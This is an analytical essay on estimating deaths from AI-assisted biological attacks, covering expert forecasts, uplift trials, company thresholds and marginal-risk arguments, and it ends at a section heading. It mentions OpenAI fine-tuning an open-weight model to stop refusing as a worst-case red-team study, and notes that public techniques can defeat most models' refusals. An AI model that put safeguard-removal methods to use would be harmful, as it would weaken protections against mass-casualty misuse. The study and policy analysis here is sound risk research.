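The Forecasting Research Institute has run the largest survey so far on AI and biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual probability, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached one of thirteen levels of ability, and again assuming that safeguards were in place.

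The table below shows the median expert's answers. The last column multiplies each probability by 100,000 deaths, the smallest death toll that counts, so it gives the minimum expected deaths.

| Assumption | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
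| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards against misuse and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the generalist forecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI. The fall to 0.4% is the survey's most useful result for developers, since it suggests specialists expect safeguards to remove most of the added risk. It does not show how much of that reduction a company could achieve alone, because the forecast also assumes a legal duty on firms that make DNA.

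The answers are not fully consistent. Non-experts who can make a virus seem more alarming than a model with a high score on a written test, but participants gave the higher probability to the test. Participants had also presumably allowed for some AI progress by 2028 in their baseline. Subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% therefore does not cleanly measure what AI adds.

Most survey participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Anyone who took the survey literally would then have moved their estimate of the yearly risk towards 1.5%.

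*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 people, conducted before the results of the laboratory trial came out. Their median forecast was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. This matched the first panel's baseline, although the test score that panel had linked to a fivefold rise was by then several months old. The panels differed, and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars in damage. Companies had also introduced new safeguards in the meantime, which might explain why the forecast was no higher. Even so, people may be poor at predicting how a test result will change their beliefs.

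The second panel made the opposite mistake about practical work. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with language models to complete the core laboratory tasks, and about 5% did. Virologists overestimated the most and superforecasters the least. After seeing the results, 26 people lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%.

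Before the panel saw the trial results, a quarter of its members put the yearly probability at 0.005% or below and another quarter put it at 1% or above, a 200-fold gap. The range narrowed after they saw the results and each other's answers, which Parry and colleagues treat as growing consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor offer another explanation for such convergence, which is that forecasters with little evidence tend to settle around whatever median they have already seen.

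### When a wide range changes the decision

Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it cannot change a decision, even when it makes predictions more accurate. The width of a range therefore matters only if the decision would change somewhere within that range.

Suppose a company will block a kind of help if doing so would prevent more than 500 expected deaths a year. If Righetti's range is sound and the block would prevent every death in it, then any value from 1,200 to 305,000 would lead the company to block the help, and narrowing the range would not change that decision.

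A threshold of 8,000 deaths, regulators' usual cap on individual risk applied to the whole world, gives a different result. The company would leave the help available at 1,200 deaths and block it at 305,000. The range alone does not settle the decision, so further research could be very valuable.

Few restrictions prevent every death, since some attackers would get around them or use other tools. The table shows what happens when a restriction prevents only part of the harm.

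| Share of deaths the block prevents | Deaths prevented a year | Line at 500 | Line at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,200–305,000 | Block | Depends on the value |
| Half | 600–152,500 | Block | Depends on the value |
| A tenth | 120–30,500 | Depends on the value | Depends on the value |
| A hundredth | 12–3,050 | Depends on the value | Do not block |

The bottom of the range is only 2.4 times 500, so if the block prevents less than about 42% of the deaths, the lower values no longer justify it. Doubt about the threat model has the same effect. A company that sees a 70% chance that the threat model is sound, expects no deaths otherwise, and thinks the block would prevent half the deaths should multiply the range by 0.35, which lowers the bottom to 420. Peppin and colleagues question whether the range is the right one at all, so their objection can reopen a decision that seemed settled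 despite the uncertainty.

When the range crosses the line, the company needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. If it goes by the average, the top of the range dominates. A 3% chance that the true figure is 305,000 contributes 9,150 expected deaths, which alone exceeds 8,000. Brown and Cox's advice to limit the worst outcome also favours a block, unless the block itself does comparable harm. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of reasoning because a speculative extreme can justify almost any restriction. Two companies could accept the same range and line and still decide differently, and publishing the range would not show which was right.

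The width of the range made little difference in the dispute over enhanced pathogens. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate spans a factor of 700, but all of it lies above 500 deaths a year, while Fouchier's frequency implies less than one death a year even assuming the worst pandemic. A better estimate of the death toll would not have moved either side's figure across that line, though better evidence on how often several precautions fail together might have.

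## Whether an uplift score can settle the decision alone

An uplift score is the most exact figure about biological misuse that developers publish. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people who planned a biological attack with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people who had only the internet, and wrote that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk at acceptable levels. A company could in principle decide by comparing those two numbers, but estimating extra deaths also requires a rate of attacks and a death toll, and Anthropic has published neither.

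### Anthropic's planning trial

Few developers had run such trials by then. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies published that July, credits only Anthropic with one.

For the trial, Anthropic hired participants through two recruitment companies and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Deloitte, a consultancy, marked the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

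| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant made critical failures, so a score of 63% is a grade for a written plan, not a 63% chance of success. If one critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, the success rate was zero in all three groups, and the ratio of success rates cannot be calculated.

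A ratio of average marks can also fail to reflect what the best participants achieve, and a catastrophic attack needs only one capable attacker. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the marks follow a bell curve, about 1 in 10 people with Opus 4 would score above 80%, compared with about 1 in 86,000 with only the internet. The ratio between those shares is around 8,000, compared with 2.53 for the averages. Real marks would not follow a bell curve that far out, so the 8,000 means little in itself. However, in an earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7, one Anthropic employee did score 91% when the group's average was 57%.

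The groups were also too small to establish whether Opus 4's uplift was above or below 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have given a ratio of exactly 2.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.6.

### Where 2.8 and 5 came from

The two multipliers first appear in the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had originally preregistered a threshold based on participants' scores. An average of 80% among participants with the model would indicate that it needed ASL-3 protections, while an average below 50% would suggest that their plans had several key steps wrong. The company then added a second test, writing that "further threat analysis" suggested that an uplift of at least 5 times in a "real-world" trial would mean significant additional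 risk, and that an uplift of at most 2.8 times would keep risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic used similar thresholds for its written trial, although it considered a written trial a much weaker stand-in for reality. A real attacker also needs practical skill, materials and persistence, so a given multiplier in a written trial should correspond to less real-world danger. Anthropic therefore regarded the borrowed thresholds as conservative.

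The two kinds of trial have different starting points. In a real-world trial where 1% of people succeed without help, a fivefold uplift means that 5% succeed with it. In the written trial, the control group already scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would mean a score of 125%. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research institute Epoch AI raised this puzzle in June 2025 in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They acknowledged that the scale might run past 100%, but Anthropic's card did not give the scale's range.

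If marks are capped at 100%, no model could have shown more than a fourfold uplift over that control group. Even if Opus 4 had helped every participant write a perfect plan, the uplift would have fallen short of "significant additional risk". Participants using the model could have reached the lower line by averaging 70%, but the score needed depends on the control group. In the two Sonnet 3.7 trials, internet-only participants averaged 24% and 27%, so the scores needed were 67% and 76%. If a company recruited people who could score 40% unaided, even perfect plans would give an uplift of 2.5, which is acceptable under Anthropic's rule.

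The Opus 4 card gives an alternative to the fivefold line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg guessed at the formula:

raw uplift = (score with the model − score without it) ÷ score with the model

On that reading, raw uplift is the share of the result that depends on the model. A fivefold uplift is then always a raw uplift of exactly 0.8, so the alternative is the same threshold in different units. The ceiling remains, because even perfect plans would give a raw uplift of only 0.75 if the control group scored 25%.

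Deloitte also revised the scoring rubric between trials. Sonnet 3.7's uplift over its control groups was about 2.1 times under the original rubric and 1.53 times under the revised one, but the threshold stayed at 2.8. Anthropic does not explain whether its threat analysis still supported that threshold under the new rubric.

### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

The nearest thing to a "real-world" trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus,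 without protocols or human guidance. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

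Participants with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference narrowly short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

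The low completion rates made the trial less able to detect uplift. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group to finish the core tasks, nearly three times the share that did. At the observed rate, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which here means about 2.65 times as many people finishing. It would therefore miss an uplift of that size, which is close to Anthropic's threshold, about one time in four.

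Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Newer models make fewer errors, and users are learning to get more out of them. The result may also overstate the risk, because the laboratory and materials were already in place and a real attacker would have to find them.

Scores from models of the same generation vary widely with the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without.

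| Trial | What the researchers measured | Uplift | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based biology problems | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Marks for a written plan | 2.53 | Not given |
| Hong and colleagues, all tasks pooled | Success on a typical laboratory task | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, main outcome | Completion of three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

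A company would find its model well above a 2.8 threshold if it used the first trial, and below it if it used any of the others. The trials differed in both participants and tasks, so the table does not isolate the cause. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often beat novices who were using them, which suggests that measured uplift could rise as people get better at using the models, even if the models don't change.

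An uplift score also depends on whether it covers one step or a whole attack. An uplift of 1.42 on each of three steps would compound to 2.86, just above Anthropic's acceptable level, and over five steps to 5.8, above its "significant" level. However, Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. Two careful assessors could still reach opposite conclusions if a threshold does not specify whether it applies to a step or to a whole attack.

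### One multiplier, many death tolls

Even a perfect trial would leave the main question open. If would-be attackers make *a* attempts a year, each with a chance *s* of succeeding without AI, and a success kills *h* people, then a model that multiplies the chance of success by *m* adds

added deaths per year = a × s × h × (m − 1)

An uplift trial estimates *m*. The table applies three of the multipliers above to an attack that would kill one million people, at different yearly probabilities (a × s) of such an attack without AI.

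| Yearly chance without AI | Deaths added at 1.42 | Deaths added at 2.53 | Deaths added at 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,200 | 15,300 | 18,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 420 | 1,530 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 18 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The result changes by a factor of about four across a row and by a factor of 100,000 down a column. The gap between Opus 4's score and Anthropic's threshold decides whether the model passes, but it corresponds to a difference of less than 20% in added deaths.

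The table also shows why a "modest" uplift is not necessarily a small risk. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the uplift of 1.42 from the laboratory trial would add 420 expected deaths a year, with a range from 260 fewer to 1,620 more. At a base rate of 1 in 10 million, a fivefold uplift would add less than one expected death every two years.

The base rate has to describe the same people as the trial. Anthropic and Hong and colleagues tested novices or near-novices, so their multipliers apply only to attacks by such people. The baseline in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey was at least 300 expected deaths a year from large human-caused epidemics. If novices accounted for all of that risk, an uplift of 2.8 would add 540 deaths a year. If they accounted for a tenth of it, and skilled groups or accidents for the rest, it would add 54.

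A test of statistical significance doesn't fill this gap. Amazon's safety framework sets its threshold at "material uplift", which Stelling and colleagues criticised the company for not defining. In July 2026, researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights proposed a definition in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It requires a difference that is both statistically significant and of meaningful size. The researchers compared people who planned without a model, people who planned with one from the start, and people who used one to revise an earlier plan. Experts then estimated the probability that each plan would cause mass casualties. These estimates are closer to expected harm than a rubric score is.

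Gupta and colleagues count any scenario aimed at 100 or more casualties, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A biological effect too small or too noisy to confirm could still account for more expected deaths than the radiological one, because a pandemic could kill many thousands of times more people than the smallest scenario they count. Statistical significance shows how sure the researchers are that the model made some difference, and it depends partly on how many participants the study had.

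### Working backwards from 2.8

An acceptable multiplier implies an acceptable number of deaths. A company that accepts an uplift of up to 2.8 accepts added deaths of up to 1.8 times the baseline. The table shows the baseline at which 2.8 would be the right maximum for each of three possible limits on added deaths. The numbers are illustrative, and none comes from Anthropic.

| Limit on added deaths a year | Yearly chance without AI, if an attack kills 1 million | Yearly chance without AI, if an attack kills 10 million |
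|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 18 million |
| 500 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 8,000 | 1 in 225 | 1 in 2,250 |

If novices have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing a million people without AI, an uplift threshold of 2.8 permits 1,800 additional expected deaths a year. A reader who thinks the chance is 1 in 10 million will find the same threshold needlessly strict, since it would hold back a model over a fifth of an expected death a year.

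Anthropic's two lines, at uplifts of 2.8 and 5, fit a single limit on added deaths only if the company knows the baseline to within a factor of about 2.2. An uplift of 2.8 adds 1.8 times the baseline, and an uplift of 5 adds 4 times the baseline. If the limit separating acceptable from significant risk were 500 added deaths a year, the baseline would have to be between 125 and 278 expected deaths a year for the first amount to fall below the limit and the second above it. The factor of 2.2 is the same for any limit. Righetti's estimate for lone attackers with AI help, by comparison, spans a factor of about 250.

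More charitably, the gap between 2.8 and 5 may be a buffer against errors in the trial, with the base rate fixed at a central guess. Or Anthropic's analysts may have asked experts when extra help would start to matter and never calculated expected deaths. In that case the company would still be accepting an increase of 1.8 times the baseline, without knowing how many expected deaths that added.

Anthropic has probably done part of the calculation. In the Opus 4 card, it writes that it estimates success rates over the whole process for people with and without a model, and that its best estimates of real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model". It considers some of its thresholds and results too sensitive to publish, but it shares the complete assessment with outside testers, who may therefore know which base rate goes with 2.8. The public doesn't know that base rate, and an attacker would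 learn very little from it alone.

### What outsiders could check

Ho and Berg also examined eight AI companies and found that, apart from well-known public tests, the companies gave so little detail about most biological evaluations that readers had to take the results on trust. They accepted that some secrecy protects the public, but doubted that this explained all of it, since knowing the range of possible scores would not help an attacker. They added that companies have an incentive to test too little.

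Anthropic did better than its competitors in Ho and Berg's comparison. It described ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, and it was the only company to publish risk thresholds for particular tests. The 125% criticism was possible largely because Anthropic had published a number that others could check. Despite their criticisms, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3 to Opus 4, because the evidence made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out.

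A second comparison, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. All three reports predate the standard. Eight of its 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none.

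None of the companies had specified what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion, which bears directly on whether a score can settle a decision. Reed and colleagues credited Anthropic with publishing thresholds for individual tests, but wanted companies to explain how they combine test results into a judgment.

In the planning trial, Opus 4 scored below the limit for acceptable risk. On one of two long virology exercises it scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as a sign that a model needs ASL-3. On the other it scored 0.72, in a middle zone that calls for more testing. The three results support different conclusions, and Anthropic published no rule for weighing them.

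Reed and colleagues, all three of whom helped write the standard, left uplift trials out of their count because its first version covers only question-and-answer tests. For uplift trials, the standard provisionally advises evaluators to disclose how they chose and designed the task, and to describe participants' education, biological background and experience with AI. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to assume which traits matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically skilled than many attackers. Anthropic used its own staff in one of the Sonnet 3.7 trials, and they scored higher than outside participants both with and without the model, though the uplift was about 2.1 in each group.

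Careful wording would make some of these limits clear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name the system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead of writing "uplift study". Anthropic's result would then be described as the effect of Claude Opus 4, without safeguards, on the marks that contractors received for written plans, compared with basic internet access. Readers would see that the result measures written plans and that an estimate of deaths needs other information.

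### Using a score to rank models

Defenders of uplift scores can reply that a developer can tell which of two models is more dangerous without knowing how many deaths either might cause. If the base rate and death toll are the same for both models, the one with the higher multiplier adds more expected deaths, whatever those values are.

Anthropic's results partly support the reply. On the same rubric, the trial scored Sonnet 3.7 at 1.53, Sonnet 4 at 1.70 and Opus 4 at 2.53. Deloitte's experts, who questioned the models separately, thought Sonnet 4 was similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and Opus 4 was also well ahead in the virology exercises. With that ranking, a company can apply stronger safeguards to any new model that is clearly ahead of every model it has already judged safe to release, and keep them until someone shows that the new model does not need them.

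Anthropic reasoned similarly when it restricted Opus 4 as a precaution. The model's uplift score of 2.53 was below the published threshold but close enough to cause concern, so the score contributed to the decision but did not settle it.

The reply works less well for Sonnet 4, which scored 1.70 and which Anthropic released under the lighter ASL-2 protections. Ranking below Opus 4 shows that Sonnet 4 is the safer of the two, but not that it is safe enough. If the measured 1.70 carried over to real attacks, releasing it without safeguards would add 700 expected deaths a year to a baseline of 1,000, or 7 to a baseline of 10. Anthropic had good reasons to think the real effect was smaller, including the critical failures in every plan and a 2024 pilot laboratory study in which eight people completed basic tasks equally well with and without Claude. Those reasons lower the estimate of *m*, but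 judging the remaining risk acceptable still requires some view of the baseline.

Ranking is also unreliable when the assessment of the comparison model is in doubt. If a company compares each new model only with the last one it released, an unnoticed mistake about the first model carries over to all the others. A fixed reference point helps. Anthropic used one when it measured success against the tools available in 2023.

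Since then Anthropic has turned its trials towards the higher threshold, for novel weapons and more capable attackers. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, no longer lists the planning trial, and Anthropic ran a virology trial aimed at the next safety level instead. A multiplier is harder to use at this threshold. Suppose a company accepts an uplift of 2.8 for attacks that would kill ten million people, then considers a weapon that could kill a hundred million, with the same yearly chance of an attack. To keep added deaths within the same limit, it could accept an uplift of only 1.18. In a trial the size of Anthropic's, with a control group averaging 25%, the difference would be four or five marks out of a hundred, far too small to distinguish from chance.

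## How benefits and other companies' models enter the judgment

To decide whether to restrict a model, even a developer that knew exactly how many deaths the model would add would still need to know what people lose when it blocks biological help, and whether attackers would use another company's model instead. Developers mostly answer both questions in words rather than numbers, as they do for the risk itself.

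### A cost-benefit test with no unit

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It set its verbal risk ratings, the highest of which was "low", beside a description of the good it does. A conventional cost-benefit analysis would convert everything into one unit, usually money, and compare the totals. Anthropic's policy page (2026) describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the first report gave numbers for test scores and described the risk itself in words.

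Anthropic described benefits that come from its place among the leading AI companies, concentrating on what it adds beyond the rest of the industry. It puts extra effort into uses such as medicine and education, develops safety techniques that competitors can copy, and advises governments. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for nonprofit organisations and tools for reading scientific literature, which more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days.

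The test therefore applies to whether Anthropic should carry on as a company. It does not show whether the burden a particular classifier places on biologists outweighs the expected deaths it prevents.

To check the conclusion, a reader would need a figure for at least one side. As in the earlier example, the rating for known weapons could cover anything from one expected death a year to 1,000. If a life is worth $10 million, an illustrative value, the benefits would have to exceed $10 million a year in the first case and $10 billion in the second. Anthropic could easily defend the first claim but would need to argue for the second.

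Anthropic expected its account of the benefits to become "more load-bearing" if risks rose, which suggests that in February its argument rested mostly on the low risk ratings. By August it had revised its known-weapons rating for the worse and, The Next Web reports, raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low. Without a figure for the benefits, nobody outside the company can tell how much further the ratings could worsen before the test failed.

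Anthropic also said that its models may help other developers build similar ones sooner, because competitors copy their outputs, learn from leaks or use Anthropic's success to attract investment. Those competitors may not have comparable safeguards. Anthropic thought it unclear whether faster progress raises or lowers risk overall, and called such factors "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze". These factors have probably grown since. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI assistance had made its own research significantly faster.

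### What a restriction costs biology

Anthropic used the same test to argue against a restriction when discussing novel weapons. Blocking every use that might contribute to such a weapon could slow beneficial research in the life sciences. Anthropic wrote that it was "not clear" whether any way of reducing the risk to very low levels would pass a cost-benefit test for society.

The doubt is reasonable, but it depends on quantities that Anthropic did not estimate. Suppose a novel weapon would kill 100 million people, and a block on all such research would delay a treatment that saves 20,000 lives a year by one month, causing about 1,700 deaths. If the model added 1 in 10,000 to the chance of an attack that year, the block would prevent 10,000 expected deaths, more than the delay would cause. If the model added only 1 in a million, the block would prevent 100 and do more harm than good. Anthropic's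 verbal estimate of the likelihood is consistent with either probability.

Since then Anthropic has looked for a compromise, beginning with the classifiers and vetted access it introduced in June. In the July version of its policy, it promises protections that cover "the most likely vectors" for novel weapons, and so accepts that some less likely routes will stay open.

Exemptions let a company keep much of the benefit while blocking everyone else. The largest single arrangement in February covered up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company. Anthropic set no limit, beyond its computing capacity, on the number of US government users with security clearances, which millions of people hold. Businesses qualify if they have a legitimate need, and since November 2025 staff have also asked whether an organisation's work could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. Anthropic considered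 it "unlikely, though not implausible" that an attacker would exploit an exemption, and expected to grant more.

In the earlier example, unrestricted access for 50,000 contractors added 12.5 expected deaths a year, so a rough estimate for 10,000 people, on the same assumptions, is 2.5. If vetting admitted only people a tenth as likely to attack, the figure would fall to 0.25. But professional biologists are also more skilled than the average user, and if access raised their chance of success by ten times as much as the average user's, the figure would return to 2.5.

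On these assumptions the exemptions look easy to justify, since 10,000 researchers working faster could well save more than a few lives a year. Anthropic instead weighs business need against the plausibility of misuse, and two reviewers could weigh these quite differently.

### Marginal and absolute risk in company policies

Before 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3 of its policy dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It considers this likely enough to prepare for, but does not claim that it has happened yet.

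Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. This change makes little difference for known biological weapons, because Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better regardless of competitors. For novel weapons, what it plans and what it recommends differ more. It recommends that developers withstand even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about SL4, the second-highest level on a scale devised by RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, but ASL-3 does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

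Anthropic has also set rules for using a marginal-risk argument, which it defines as the claim that its own systems' risks are "relatively lower" given those that other systems unavoidably pose. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument to justify going ahead, it must describe its competitors' abilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

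GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the reports give Anthropic a way to signal its view of the risk from the whole industry. These are real obligations, but Anthropic can meet all of them without estimating either kind of risk numerically. It also decides for itself whether the industry-wide risk is high enough to trigger them.

Critics objected mainly to the loss of the unconditional promise. One commenter in the online forum discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The commentator thezvi used the phrase "you should see the other guy" to sum up the case for low marginal risk in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

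thezvi also noticed a gap in the commitments. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to match them. It makes no promise for the case of a close competitor with weaker safeguards, which thezvi considers the most likely one. Those commitments concern models that can automate AI research, so they do not directly decide how Anthropic handles biology, but they show how far its restraint may depend on others.

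In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A company whose competitors already offer the same dangerous help could always meet the last condition.

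### OpenAI's worst-case study of an open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot make people use classifiers when they run a model on their own computers, and it cannot withdraw the model after release. OpenAI therefore relied more than in earlier releases on a comparison with models already available.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers both the larger model's own biological ability and the marginal risk of the release. It examines whether attackers could train that model up to the High threshold and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

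In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology tests. It still scored below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3.

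The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, usually by a small margin. It was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that could also browse the web, in the SecureBio tests. It was clearly ahead of all the other open models on one test of laboratory troubleshooting. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release posed "minimal marginal risk", and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

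OpenAI did not train the competing models in the same way as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The true lead of gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than measured, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But OpenAI acknowledged that it may not have drawn out everything gpt-oss could do, and that it ignored differences such as how easy each model is to modify. Because gpt-oss stayed below the High capability threshold, OpenAI did not have to decide whether a low marginal risk would justify releasing a model above that threshold.

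Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open releases could raise the available capability to High or Critical without any one release making a clear jump. An open model stays available, so every later developer can count it in the baseline. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the best one already available. Each developer could call its own contribution modest, but after eleven releases the chance would be about 2.85 times as high as at the start, just above the 2.8 times that Anthropic once treated as the limit of acceptable uplift.

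### Five developers and 12,000 expected deaths

The same problem arises when several companies sell similar models. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models that together add 12,000 expected deaths a year, a figure towards the lower end of Righetti's range for lone attackers. Each model attracts a fifth of the would-be attackers. When a developer completely blocks the dangerous help, 95% of the attackers who would have used its model switch to one that is still unblocked, and 5% give up.

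| Developers that block the help | Expected deaths a year | Deaths prevented by the latest to block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | – |
| One | 11,880 | 120 |
| Two | 11,760 | 120 |
| Three | 11,640 | 120 |
| Four | 11,520 | 120 |
| All five | 0 | 11,520 |

As long as none of the five developers blocks the help, each can truthfully report that its own model adds 120 expected deaths a year, or 1% of the total of 12,000. The five reports add up to 600 deaths, and the other 11,400 appear in none of them. If the developers divided the total equally, each would be responsible for 2,400. If a regulator limited each company to 500 added deaths, all five would be under the limit when judged by marginal risk but over it when judged by an equal share.

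A company can defend going ahead by arguing that stopping alone would achieve little and might mean giving up a lot. In this example, stopping alone would prevent 120 deaths a year. But if the company lost its place among the leading developers as a result, it might lose the chance to develop safeguards that others copy. If those safeguards would have prevented more than 120 deaths a year, stopping alone would do more harm than good.

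This defence is much stronger for a pause in development than for a block on some biological help. Anthropic has kept its classifiers since May 2025 and still competes with the other leading developers. The loss to medicine is also not a good reason for one company to refuse such a block, because biologists can switch models as easily as attackers can. Suppose a block by all five developers would cause 3,000 deaths a year by slowing research. If 95% of biologists also switch, a block by one developer would cause 30 deaths and prevent 120. It would be inconsistent for a company to compare the small risk it adds with the whole value of AI to biology.

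A company that acts alone may also influence the others, which is part of Anthropic's stated plan. If the company's block made it one percentage point more likely that all five would follow, that would prevent about 119 more expected deaths a year, nearly doubling the value of the block.

The main objection to reporting marginal risk alone is that no developer's report then shows the total. Anthropic tries to address this by also rating absolute risk, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the inclusion of both in August. But the absolute rating assumes that all developers have models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose one of the five developers has safeguards that stop 95% of the harm and the other four have none. The industry would add 600 expected deaths a year if all five had those safeguards, but nearly 12,000 with only one developer using them.

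In February Anthropic gave both kinds of risk the same verbal ratings. It also wrote that publicly known techniques could defeat the refusals of most current models unless classifiers protected those models. It therefore had reason to think the risk from the whole industry was higher than its absolute rating suggested.

An estimate that covers all models of a given ability, such as Righetti's, avoids the problem because nobody has to work out which company's model an attacker would have used. A developer could publish that total beside its own marginal figure. Readers who saw 120 next to 12,000 would know that the marginal figure was small only because four other companies were offering the same help.

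## Why companies have not published fatality figures

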